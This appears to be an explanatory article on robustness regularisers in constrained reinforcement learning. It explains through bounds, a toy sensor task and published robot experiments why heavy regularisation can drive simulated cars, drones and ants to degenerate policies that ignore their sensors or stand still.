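# Robustness-performance trade-offs and degenerate conservative policies in regularised reinforcement learning

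## What is a robustness regulariser, and what is a degenerate conservative policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Researchers have trained walking robots, game players and driving systems this way. These systems can be brittle, and a small sensor error is sometimes enough to make a competent robot fail.

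One common remedy is to add a second term, called a robustness regulariser, to the quantity that training maximises. It penalises the agent for behaving differently, or for earning less, when something in its situation changes slightly. This often works, but an agent that does almost nothing also has little behaviour to change. If the regulariser is weighted too heavily, or penalises the wrong changes, training can settle on such an agent. The rule this agent follows, called a degenerate conservative policy, earns little, does little harm and looks very steady.

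### A robot between two lines

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars, drones and "ants" to run along a track with a boundary line on either side. Each robot earned reward for running fast along the track and incurred a cost for crossing a line or exceeding a speed limit set for that robot.

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the robot's position, speed and joint angles), a set of actions (its motor commands), a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $r$, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

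A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward the policy collects, with later rewards counting for less. Training aims at a high expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

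### The limit on cost

One could subtract the cost of crossing a line from the reward and train on the difference. Liu and colleagues argue against this, because somebody then has to guess the exchange rate between speed and safety, and the single number that comes out is hard to interpret. The alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps a separate running total of cost, $J_C(\pi)$, and sets a limit $d$ on it:

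$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A policy is feasible if it respects the limit. The optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest return.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\mu \ge 0$ that acts as a price on excess cost:

$$\min_{\mu \ge 0} \max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight, raising it if violations exceed the limit and lowering it if they are below the limit. If a robot keeps crossing the lines, the penalty therefore rises until it outweighs the reward gained by crossing. Once the robot stays inside the lines, the penalty falls again.

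The best policy for such a problem tends to be fragile. Liu and colleagues call a problem "tempting" when some forbidden policy would earn more reward than the best permitted one, as when the robot could run faster by ignoring its speed limit. They prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly at the limit, provided the agent may choose at random between whole policies at the start of an episode. If the expected cost were below the limit, the agent could follow the forbidden policy in a small fraction of episodes, earn more on average and still respect the limit, so the original policy would not have been optimal. Because the optimal policy has no margin, any disturbance that adds cost pushes it over the limit.

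### What a perturbation can alter

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey, sort disturbances by the part of the decision process they affect. Robust training in their general form looks for the policy with the best return under the worst disturbance in an allowed set:

$$\max_\pi \min_{U \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi, U)$$

Here $U$ stands for any one of the elements in this table.

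| Target | What changes | On the running track |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The agent reads a false state, while the true state stays as it was | The position sensor is off by ten centimetres |
| Actions | The robot carries out a different action from the one its policy chose | A motor delivers less force than the command called for |
| Dynamics | The same action in the same state leads somewhere else | The track is wet, or the robot carries a load |
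| Reward | The agent receives a false score | The speed reading behind the reward is wrong during training |

The borders between these rows are partly a matter of convention. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts action noise as a change of dynamics because the noise enters after the policy has chosen an action. Its comparison of disturbances draws on *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark that can disrupt observations, actions and the environment. For one simulated runner trained without noise, random noise on the observations reduced the return more than noise of the same numerical size on the actions. This does not show that observation noise is more harmful in general, because noise of the same numerical size may not be an equally strong disturbance in both cases. *RobustRLlib* (2026), another benchmark, also includes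 shifts in cost and timing, such as a delay between a sensor reading and the action taken in response.

Most of the regularisers discussed below concern observations. For these, the perturbation set $B(s)$ contains every reading the agent might receive when the true state is $s$, usually all readings within some distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. A policy's clean performance is its return and cost when every reading is correct, and its worst-case performance is its return and cost under the most damaging readings in the set.

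In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) define a related measure, robustness regret, as a policy's return without noise minus the same policy's return under a given pattern of noise. Suppose one robot gets a return of 500 with accurate sensors and 450 with noisy ones, while another gets 1 with either. The first has a regret of 50 and the second a regret of 0, although the first performs far better in both conditions. They therefore warn that robustness "may not be desirable at any price".

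### The regulariser

A regularised agent maximises its return minus a weighted penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\, R(\pi)$$

$R(\pi)$ is the robustness regulariser, and the regularisation weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. At $\lambda = 0$, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice of policy depends less on differences in return and more on differences in $R$.

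The expression resembles the one for the safety limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) points out that $\lambda$ is in effect a Lagrange multiplier that never updates, because researchers typically try several values, pick one and keep it throughout training. The penalty weight on crossing lines falls once the robot stays inside them, whereas a fixed $\lambda$ keeps penalising every remaining change in behaviour, including the changes the robot makes to steer.

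Much of this work started from the regulariser in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In their setup, an adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false reading $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$. The policy chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the next state depends on $s$ and that action. In their example, a car relies on a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

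Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary can do only limited damage to a policy whose action probabilities barely depend on which nearby reading it receives:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

$V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ with correct readings, and $\tilde{V}_\pi(s)$ is the same quantity under the worst adversary. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward, but not on the policy.

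Andam and colleagues found that the original constant was wrong and replaced it with $2\max|r|/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the correction is only about 1%, which matters less than the constant's size. With rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 20,000, while returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if every allowed false reading shifts the action probabilities by less than one percentage point. The bound is more useful as a reason to penalise such shifts than as a guarantee for any particular robot.

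Total variation is awkward to compute for most policies, so Zhang and colleagues penalise a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which bounds it from above. For an agent that draws its actions from a bell curve with mean $m_\theta(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty becomes

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(m_\theta(\hat{s}) - m_\theta(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(m_\theta(\hat{s}) - m_\theta(s)\big)$$

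where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the neural network. For each state the robot has visited, the algorithm looks for the nearby reading that would move the average action furthest. It squares that shift, measured against the policy's own randomness, and adds up the results.

Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start its search for the worst reading at the true state, because the shift in the network's output is zero there and so is its gradient. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem either by computing an upper bound on how far the output could move or by adding random noise to the search.

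In their experiments, the penalty worked as intended. On a simulated humanoid, an agent trained with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) averaged a return of about 5,271 without attacks and 884 under the strongest attack they tried. With the regulariser, the averages were about 6,624 and 6,074, so both clean return and robustness improved. They had to search for a suitable weight, trying values from 0.003 to 1 for PPO. For a second algorithm, whose penalty was scaled differently, they tried 0.1 to 3 on two simple tasks and 30 to 1,000 on the others. A designer has little reason to expect a weight chosen for one robot to suit another.

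Two later methods, RADIAL (2021) and WocaR-RL (2022), include reward in the robustness term. RADIAL minimises the ordinary training loss under worst-case observations, and WocaR-RL steers the policy towards actions whose value stays high under attack. Zhang and colleagues' penalty does not include reward, and it is zero for any policy that ignores its observations, regardless of how much reward that policy earns.

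### When caution becomes degenerate

A degenerate conservative policy has low reward and low cost and changes little under perturbation, even though a much better policy is available. The better policy would also stay within the cost limit under the perturbations the designer has decided to guard against.

A tester can measure reward, cost and steadiness on the policy itself, but needs a comparison to show that a better policy was available. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some regularised drones earned a reward of 0.3 where the unregularised ones earned 346. They marked an agent as failing if its clean reward was under 30% of the unregularised agent's. This rule is useful, but it isn't specific to degenerate caution, because it also applies to agents that earn little and still break the safety limit.

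Many cautious policies are not degenerate. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies a different regulariser, which rewards the agent for keeping many actions open. As the regulariser's weight rises, the agent stays further from the forbidden region and takes longer to reach its target, but it still gets there. The delay may be acceptable to someone who needs the safety margin.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case. A simulated hopping robot has to reach a target safely while keeping down a running cost similar to energy use. The setting $p$ is the required probability of success. At $p = 0$, the robot showed "near-stationary behaviors", with minimal cost and a very low rate of reaching the target. At settings from 0.1 to 0.7, it reached the target often, at moderate extra cost. The target was therefore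 achievable, and the robot barely moved at $p = 0$ because the task signal was too weak to outweigh the cost. The method used no robustness regulariser, so the same outcome can have other causes.

### Stationary, constant and motionless

In textbooks, a "stationary" policy is one that does not change with time. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) defines it as a policy that assigns each state a distribution over actions, independent of the time step. The word can be confusing here because a robot sprinting down the track can follow a stationary policy, and usually does. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that under the standard Markov assumptions some stationary policy does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail once an adversary tampers with the observations.

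A constant policy gives the same action probabilities whatever the agent observes. It can still produce movement. For example, "full power to both wheels" will take a car down the track at speed until a bump turns it towards a line. A constant policy can also be sensible. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy world of three states in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward once an adversary swaps the states it sees, while a policy that acts at random in every state is unaffected and gets some reward.

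A robot can stay nearly still while its policy is far from constant, because holding its position may require it to keep responding to its observations. A drone hovering in gusty wind, for example, has to correct its position many times a second.

An agent can also abandon its task while still moving, so a test that checks only for motionlessness could miss it. In the *SB-TRPO* (2025) experiments, cars trained with two algorithms designed for safety stayed out of the region where the task was. On a circling task, cars trained with the same algorithms moved back and forth near the centre, which earned partial reward. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports a robot that had to press a button under greatly increased collision penalties. The policies it learned avoided touching the object at all, and returns fell to near zero.

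If every way of running down the track breaks the cost limit, the best feasible policy may be to stand still, and that policy is then optimal by Liu and colleagues' definition. Suppose the robot drifts sideways as it runs and its position sensor can be wrong by more than the width of the track. It cannot reliably steer between the lines, so if the limit allows no crossings, it should not set off. If the robot had a better sensor, or the limit allowed an occasional crossing, the same behaviour might be degenerate.

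## Why does ignoring observations count as perfect robustness?

Sensor noise affects an agent's actions only by changing its observations. A constant policy responds to every observation in the same way, so its robustness regret is zero, however little reward it earns.

An invented task illustrates this. An agent chooses once between moving left, moving right and waiting, and then the episode ends. Only one side is safe, with left and right equally likely, and a sensor indicates which. Moving to the safe side earns a reward of 1, moving to the other side earns −1 and incurs a cost of 1, and waiting earns 0 and incurs no cost.

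With a perfect sensor, the best policy is to move wherever the sensor points, which earns 1 every time. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the same policy earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so its regret is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An agent that always waits has a regret of 0. So does an agent that always moves left, because it is right half the time whatever the sensor shows.

### What noise does to a policy

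Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe noise by a table of probabilities $T(y|s)$, the chance that the agent reads $y$ when the true state is $s$. An agent with policy $\pi$ and a noisy sensor in effect follows a different policy:

$$\langle \pi, T\rangle(a|s) = \sum_{y} T(y|s)\,\pi(a|y)$$

In each true state, the agent's action probabilities become an average of the probabilities it would use for each possible reading, weighted by how likely that reading is. Robustness regret is the return lost in the change:

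$$\rho(\pi, T) = J(\pi) - J(\langle \pi, T\rangle)$$

The formula also covers an adversary that always substitutes one particular false reading. In that case $T$ puts all its probability on that reading.

For a constant policy, every term in the average is the same number, so the average equals that number and noise doesn't change the policy. The agent therefore visits each state as often as it would without noise, and its return and cost stay the same. This holds for any reward, environment or amount of noise.

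A constant policy ignores observations, so it is perfectly robust only to noise in them. A wet track or a weak motor can still change its performance.

### Four nested sets of policies

Jarne Ornia and colleagues define four nested sets of policies, and the constant policies are the smallest set. The two-sided task, with its sensor wrong 10% of the time, has examples of the policies that the larger sets add.

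| Set | Condition for membership | Example in the two-sided task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, $\bar\Pi$ | The action probabilities are the same for every reading | Always wait, or always move left |
| Fixed-point, $\Pi_T$ | Noise leaves the action probabilities unchanged in every state | Only the constant policies |
| Zero-disadvantage, $\Pi_D$ | Noise may change the actions, but not their expected value in any state | Wait if the sensor points left, and toss a coin between the sides if it points right |
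| Maximally robust, $\Pi_0$ | The regret is zero or negative | Always move to the side the sensor marks as unsafe |

Their Inclusion Theorem puts the sets in order:

$$\bar\Pi \subseteq \Pi_T \subseteq \Pi_D \subseteq \Pi_0$$

The averaging argument above gives the first inclusion. The second uses a quantity called the noise disadvantage:

$$D^\pi(s, T) = V_\pi(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \langle \pi, T\rangle(s)}\big[Q_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

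Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. The disadvantage is the expected return the agent loses if noise affects its choice only once, in state $s$. Noise does not alter a fixed-point policy, so every such policy has zero disadvantage.

The last inclusion extends this from one noisy step to a whole episode. Suppose one noisy choice loses no return in any state. Then any gap between the clean and noisy returns from a state must come from gaps at later states, discounted by $\gamma$. The largest gap is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, it must be zero.

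The examples in the table show that a policy in the largest set need not be competent. An agent that always goes to the side marked unsafe earns −1 with a perfect sensor and −0.8 with a faulty one, because sensor errors sometimes send it to the safe side. Its regret is therefore −0.2, which makes it maximally robust by the definition even though it is the worst policy available.

Some fixed-point policies are useful, though. Suppose a sorting robot's colour sensor confuses red with orange and blue with green, but never confuses a warm colour with a cold one. A policy that responds only to whether a colour is warm or cold is unaffected by this noise and can still sort the objects into two bins.

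*Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper that defined robustness regret, notes that when uniform or Gaussian noise is added to the sensor readings, the only policies it leaves unchanged are constant ones, which choose each action with the same probability in every state. If the number of states is finite, then for any action there is a state where the policy is most likely to take it. If noise leaves the policy unchanged, the action's probability in that state equals an average of its probabilities over the readings the noise can produce there. An average can equal the largest value only if every value in it is the same, so the action must have that probability at each of those readings. The same argument applies to every reading that noise can produce from those readings, and so on.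 If the noise can get from any state to any other in enough steps, the action has the same probability in every state.

A position error of ten centimetres can rule out every fixed-point policy that steers, even on a long track, because the error links each position to its neighbours, those to their own neighbours, and so on along the track. A policy that steers gently may lose very little return to such an error, but it lacks the exact invariance that the definition requires.

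### Robust whatever the task and the noise

Of the three larger sets, the fixed-point set changes with the noise, while the zero-disadvantage and maximally robust sets also change with the reward and the environment. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that the constant set depends on none of these.

Only constant policies, which ignore their observations, are guaranteed to be robust for every combination of task and noise. Any other policy responds differently to at least two observations. If noise shows the agent the second observation whenever the first is correct, the agent's behaviour in that state changes. Provided the agent ever visits the state, how often it takes some action there changes too. We can then define a task that gives a reward of 1 for each combination of state and action that the undisturbed agent reaches more often than the disturbed one, and 0 for everything else.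 In that task, the noise lowers the agent's return.

In a single task, many more policies can be maximally robust. If the reward is the same everywhere, every policy is, because noise cannot reduce the return. Jarne Ornia and colleagues state that for some reward function, only the fixed-point policies are maximally robust. But in their proof they choose the reward after fixing the policy they want to rule out. This proves the weaker result that each policy altered by noise fails to be maximally robust in some task, though perhaps not all in the same one. In the two-sided task, noise alters the coin-tossing policy in the table without reducing its return.

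Designers often don't know what noise an agent will meet. For this case, Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest training with artificial noise whose only fixed points are the constant policies. Constant policies are fixed points of every kind of noise, so a policy trained to within some distance of the constant set is at most that far from a fixed point of the real noise.

This has a drawback for robots like the colour sorter. The real noise would have allowed a policy that separates warm from cold, but the artificial noise has to cover unknown cases, so it penalises every response, including this harmless one. The method therefore also limits how much return the agent may give up, an approach called lexicographic training.

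### The bound on extra cost

A similar result holds for safety costs. Liu and colleagues asked how much extra cost an adversary can cause by falsifying a single reading. They assume that the policy's action probabilities change only gradually as the reading changes:

$$D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s'), \pi(\cdot|s)\big) \le L\,\lVert s' - s\rVert$$

The number $L$ is the policy's sensitivity. A policy with a small $L$ responds weakly to a change in its reading, and a constant policy has $L = 0$. Under this assumption, they prove that

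$$\tilde V_c(s) - V_c(s) \;\le\; 2L\epsilon\left(pC + \frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$V_c(s)$ is the expected total discounted cost from state $s$ when every reading is correct. $\tilde V_c(s)$ is the same total when the adversary falsifies the reading in $s$ but no later ones. The adversary can move the reading by at most $\epsilon$. $C$ is the largest cost the agent can incur in one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $p$ is the highest probability, over all actions available in $s$, of entering an unsafe state next.

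A false reading changes the agent's action probabilities but not its true position, so the extra cost can come only from the changed choice of action. The changes in those probabilities add up to at most $2L\epsilon$. No action can lead to an expected cost above the sum in brackets, which allows for $pC$ on the next step and the maximum cost on every later step. Multiplying this sum by $2L\epsilon$ gives the bound.

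The right-hand side falls to zero as $L$ does. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight for this reason, and note that $L = 0$ describes a constant policy. The bound is very loose away from zero. In their circling task, an agent incurs a cost of at most 1 per step for leaving the safe region, and they used $\gamma = 0.995$, so the sum in brackets is between 199 and 200. The bound guarantees that one false reading adds no more than 5 to the total cost only if the policy's action probabilities shift by no more than about 1.25 percentage points.

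With the same numbers, the term with $p$ has little effect on the bound, although Liu and colleagues take it as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. Their advice is sensible, but moving from a state where danger is one step away to one where it isn't lowers the sum in brackets only from 200 to 199. Nearly all of the bound comes from the assumption that everything goes wrong later. Lowering $L$ shrinks the whole expression, so a designer who trained against the bound would reduce the bound much more by making the agent less responsive than by moving it away from danger.

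If the adversary can falsify every reading in an episode, the corresponding bound for a policy that starts within the cost limit $d$ is

$$d + \frac{2L\epsilon K}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the maximum over all states of the bracketed sum in the single-reading bound. With the circling task's cost and discount factor, and danger one step away in at least one state, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point allows a total about 144 above the limit. No policy can have a total above 200, so the formula gives a useful guarantee only for a policy that is very nearly constant.

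Neither expression includes reward, so an agent can satisfy both by doing nothing, and the formulas do not distinguish it from an agent that completes the task with equally low sensitivity. The first expression also leaves out how much an agent loses when its readings are correct. In the two-sided task, always moving left has zero sensitivity, so false readings do not add to the agent's losses, but it still loses 0.5 on average.

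Bringing reward into the bound does not rule out poor policies, because the bound limits only the gap between clean and worst-case return, and both can be low. An agent that always waits has a gap of zero because both its returns are zero. This is true of the bound described earlier, which uses the largest shift in action probabilities in any state, and of a version proved by Andam and colleagues, which uses the average shift over the states the policy visits. Under the averaged version, an agent can also score well by never leaving the starting area, because the average excludes how it would respond anywhere else.

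### How the penalty weight changes the policy

Suppose a designer adds such a penalty to the reward in the two-sided task. With probability $q$, the agent moves to the side the sensor marks as safe, and otherwise it waits. With a correct sensor, it earns $q$ and incurs no cost. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, it earns $0.8q$, incurs a cost of $0.1q$ and has a regret of $0.2q$.

Now let training maximise the clean reward minus a penalty of $\lambda q^2$. This is the form one gets by penalising the squared difference between the policy with and without noise, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues do. The agent maximises

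$$q - \lambda q^2$$

Raising $q$ slightly adds reward at a rate of 1 and penalty at a rate of $2\lambda q$. The two balance at $q = 1/(2\lambda)$. Since $q$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the best choice is

$$q = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

The total variation distance, which Andam and colleagues use in their bounds, gives a different penalty. The policy's responses to the two possible readings differ by exactly $q$ on this measure, so the penalty is $\lambda q$ and the agent maximises $(1 - \lambda)q$. This increases with $q$ when $\lambda < 1$, so the agent always moves, and decreases with $q$ when $\lambda > 1$, so the agent always waits. When $\lambda = 1$, all values of $q$ are equally good.

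| Weight λ | Best $q$ with penalty $\lambda q^2$ | Reward, sensor 10% wrong | Cost, sensor 10% wrong | Regret | Best $q$ with penalty $\lambda q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

The middle columns describe the agent with the squared penalty. As the weight rises from 0.5 to 5, its regret, cost and reward all fall by 90% because it uses its faulty sensor less often. It has got no better at dealing with the faults, and when it moves, it still goes the wrong way one time in ten. Without the reward figures, the falls in regret and cost would look like a large gain in robustness and safety.

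With the squared penalty, clean reward declines gradually and never quite reaches zero. A very small $q$ has an even smaller square, so a little movement always earns more than the penalty takes away. Liu and colleagues counted an agent as failed if its clean reward was below 30% of the unregularised agent's, and by that rule this agent fails once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.67. With the linear penalty, the agent goes abruptly from performing perfectly at $\lambda = 0.99$ to doing nothing at $\lambda = 1.01$, so a designer who tried 0.1, 1 and 10 could easily miss the change.

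A real robot makes many decisions, and this can hide the difference. Suppose the robot faces three two-sided choices, with rewards of 0.5, 1 and 3 for moving to the safe side. As the weight on the linear penalty rises, the robot stops responding to these choices one at a time, at weights of 0.5, 1 and 3. With enough decisions of different value, its total return could fall quite smoothly even though each response disappears abruptly.

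The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the penalty formula. With 10% noise, Jarne Ornia and colleagues' squared difference is $0.01q^2$, so their formula would need a weight of 200 to have the same effect as a weight of 2 in the table. Their penalty depends on how often the sensor errs. The total variation penalty does not, because it compares the responses to two readings regardless of how likely the sensor is to confuse them. It is therefore the same for a sensor that fails once in a thousand times as for one that an adversary controls completely. Waiting is the best policy when an adversary controls the sensor, since an agent that trusts it would go the wrong way every time, but it wastes the information from a sensor that rarely fails.

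One could instead penalise the regret itself, which at least measures lost reward. In this task the penalty would be $0.2\lambda q$, and the agent would stop moving at $\lambda = 5$. Rearranging the objective shows why even this penalty can go too far:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\rho(\pi,T) = (1-\lambda)\,J(\pi) + \lambda\,J(\langle\pi,T\rangle)$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the agent maximises its return under noise, which here means always moving. When $\lambda > 1$, clean return has a negative weight, so the agent can increase its objective by doing worse when its sensors work.

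Whatever the penalty function, raising its weight $\lambda$ never increases the best policy's penalty, because a policy with a higher penalty and enough extra return to justify it would already have been better at the lower weight. If the penalty is zero only for constant policies, a large enough weight brings the best policy arbitrarily close to constant. Whether it becomes constant suddenly, slowly or only in the limit depends on how steeply the penalty rises when a policy first starts to respond to observations.

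The gradual case looks different for a robot with continuous motor commands. Suppose the robot steers left or right by an average amount $m$, with some fixed randomness. The Kullback–Leibler penalty described earlier then grows with $m^2$, and the robot can lower it by steering less each time. Smoothness regularisers in robotics can produce similarly weak responses.

### From constant to motionless

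So far the agent could only follow the sensor or wait, so waiting was the only way to make its policy constant. Now suppose it can also move to the side marked unsafe. If it does this with probability $b$ and moves to the side marked safe with probability $a$, its clean reward is $a - b$, and both penalties depend only on the difference between $a$ and $b$.

At $\lambda = 5$ with the squared penalty, the best difference is 0.1. The agent can achieve this by following the sensor 10% of the time and waiting otherwise, or by always moving, going to the apparently safe side 55% of the time and to the other side 45% of the time. The two policies earn the same reward and incur the same penalty, but when the sensor is correct, the first incurs no cost and the second incurs a cost of 0.45.

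The agent therefore comes to stand still in two steps. First, the regulariser makes it less responsive, and at the extreme leaves it with a constant policy. Always waiting, always moving left and tossing a coin between the sides all then have an average reward and a regret of 0. Any mixture of them is also constant, so the agent can shift between them without a robustness penalty. Second, moving every time has an average safety cost of 0.5 and waiting has none, so the agent favours waiting if the safety cost has any weight at all.

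Without a safety cost, the agent could learn to move constantly instead. Suppose the left side is safe 60% of the time. Always moving left then earns 0.2 on average, more than any other constant policy, so a heavily regularised agent with no safety cost in its objective would always move left. This policy also incurs an average safety cost of 0.4, so waiting is better if each unit of cost subtracts more than 0.5 from the objective.

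A cost limit has a slightly different effect from a fixed penalty. With a limit of 0.1, the best constant policy moves left 25% of the time, reaches the limit and earns 0.05. It would stop completely only if the limit were zero.

Cost can also speed up the first step if the sensor is already faulty during training. Following the sensor then earns an expected reward of 0.8 and incurs an expected cost of 0.1. With the linear penalty and no cost term in the objective, the agent stops following the sensor at a regulariser weight of 0.8. If the objective subtracts 3 for each unit of cost, the agent stops at a weight of 0.5. If it subtracts more than 8, the agent waits even without a regulariser, because the designer's objective then counts the expected harm as greater than the reward.

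## What happened when robustness regularisers were added to robots with safety limits?

In theory, a heavy robustness penalty pushes an agent towards ignoring its sensors, and a safety cost then favours standing still. In the clearest documented case of something similar, Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots with regularisers and a cost limit, and some of them ended up with no violations but almost no reward. However, the size of the penalty does not explain which robots failed, and later experiments produced the same kind of policy without a regulariser.

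### The robots and the three adversaries

Liu and colleagues trained cars, drones and ants on two tasks each. In the Run task described earlier, the reward at each step is the distance the robot has gained on a target further along the track. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius $R$:

$$r = \frac{x v_y - y v_x}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - R\right|}$$

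Here $(x, y)$ is the robot's position relative to the centre and $(v_x, v_y)$ is its velocity. The numerator is large when the robot moves fast around the centre, and the denominator reduces the reward when the robot strays from the circle. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends outside a strip narrower than the circle, so it cannot follow the whole circle without incurring some cost. In both tasks, the robot may also earn a bonus specific to its type, such as one that ants earn for keeping their feet from colliding.

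The base learner was PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. The cost limit was 5 per episode, and episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps. Liu and colleagues trained each version with five random seeds and tested every policy for 50 episodes in each condition.

Liu and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' Kullback–Leibler penalty as the regulariser and tried three ways of choosing its false reading. The original method searches for the reading that most changes the robot's action probabilities. Their cost-based version searches for the reading that would prompt the action with the highest expected future cost, and their reward-based version searches for the one that would prompt the action with the highest expected future reward. All three could shift each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones and ants.

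An adversary that raises reward can be harmful in these tempting problems, because the extra reward can come from breaking the cost limit. On Car-Run, the reward-raising attack increased an unprotected car's reward from 561 to 625 and its cost from 0.16 to 184 in a 200-step episode. An attack that lowered the reward to 497 caused no violations. Liu and colleagues therefore had good reason to train against the reward-raising adversary.

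### Three collapses and a different kind of failure

The table gives the clean performance of the unregularised robots and of the three regularised versions. Each cell shows mean reward, then mean cost.

| Task | No regulariser | Action-change version | Cost-based version | Reward-based version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.9 / 0.16 | 534.3 / 0 | 552.0 / 0 | 548.7 / 0 |
| Drone-Run | 346.1 / 0 | 338.5 / 0 | 223.1 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0 |
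| Ant-Run | 703.1 / 1.30 | 699.7 / 0.66 | 383.2 / 5.71 | 114.3 / 6.63 |
| Car-Circle | 446.8 / 1.32 | 435.8 / 0.34 | 439.2 / 0.27 | 419.9 / 0.32 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.9 / 4.55 | 599.6 / 1.71 | 480.3 / 2.70 | 336.0 / 2.80 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.7 / 4.47 | 197.9 / 3.40 | 0.65 / 0 | 0.63 / 0 |

On Drone-Run, the reward-based version earned less than a thousandth of the unregularised drone's reward. On Ant-Circle, the cost-based and reward-based versions each earned about 0.6, compared with 186.7 without a regulariser. All three regularised agents had zero cost, and attacks barely affected them. The Drone-Run agent's mean reward stayed between 0.17 and 0.86 under five different attacks, and its cost stayed at zero. These agents would have come first in their tasks if ranked by cost alone, but Liu and colleagues' 30% rule excluded them.

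These policies fit the description of a degenerate conservative policy, since the unregularised robots earned much more reward within the clean cost limit. Liu and colleagues trained other robots, using a method described below, that earned over a hundred times as much reward as these policies. Their costs under attack were low, though not always within the limit.

The reward-based version also failed on Ant-Run, which shows that a regulariser can ruin a robot's performance without making it safe. The regularised ant got a reward of 114, against 703 for the unregularised ant, but its policy was not conservative. Its mean cost without an attack was 6.6, which was above the limit of 5 and higher than the unregularised ant's. An attack raised it to 9.6.

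The spread of the results also differs between failures. On Drone-Run, the reward had a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of only 0.49, so all five training runs must have failed. A single competent drone would have raised the mean far higher. On Ant-Run, the cost-based version had a mean of 383 and a standard deviation of 257. Some runs probably produced capable ants and others poor ones, although Liu and colleagues do not give results for each seed.

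### Did the robots stand still?

Liu and colleagues report rewards and costs but not movement, so we can only infer that the failed robots stood still. The inference is fairly strong for Drone-Run, where the step rewards, apart from any bonus, add up to the drone's net progress towards the target. A total of 0.30 suggests that the drone finished about as far from the target as it started, and zero cost means that it stayed between the lines and below the speed limit. It may have hovered in place, but it could also have drifted back and forth.

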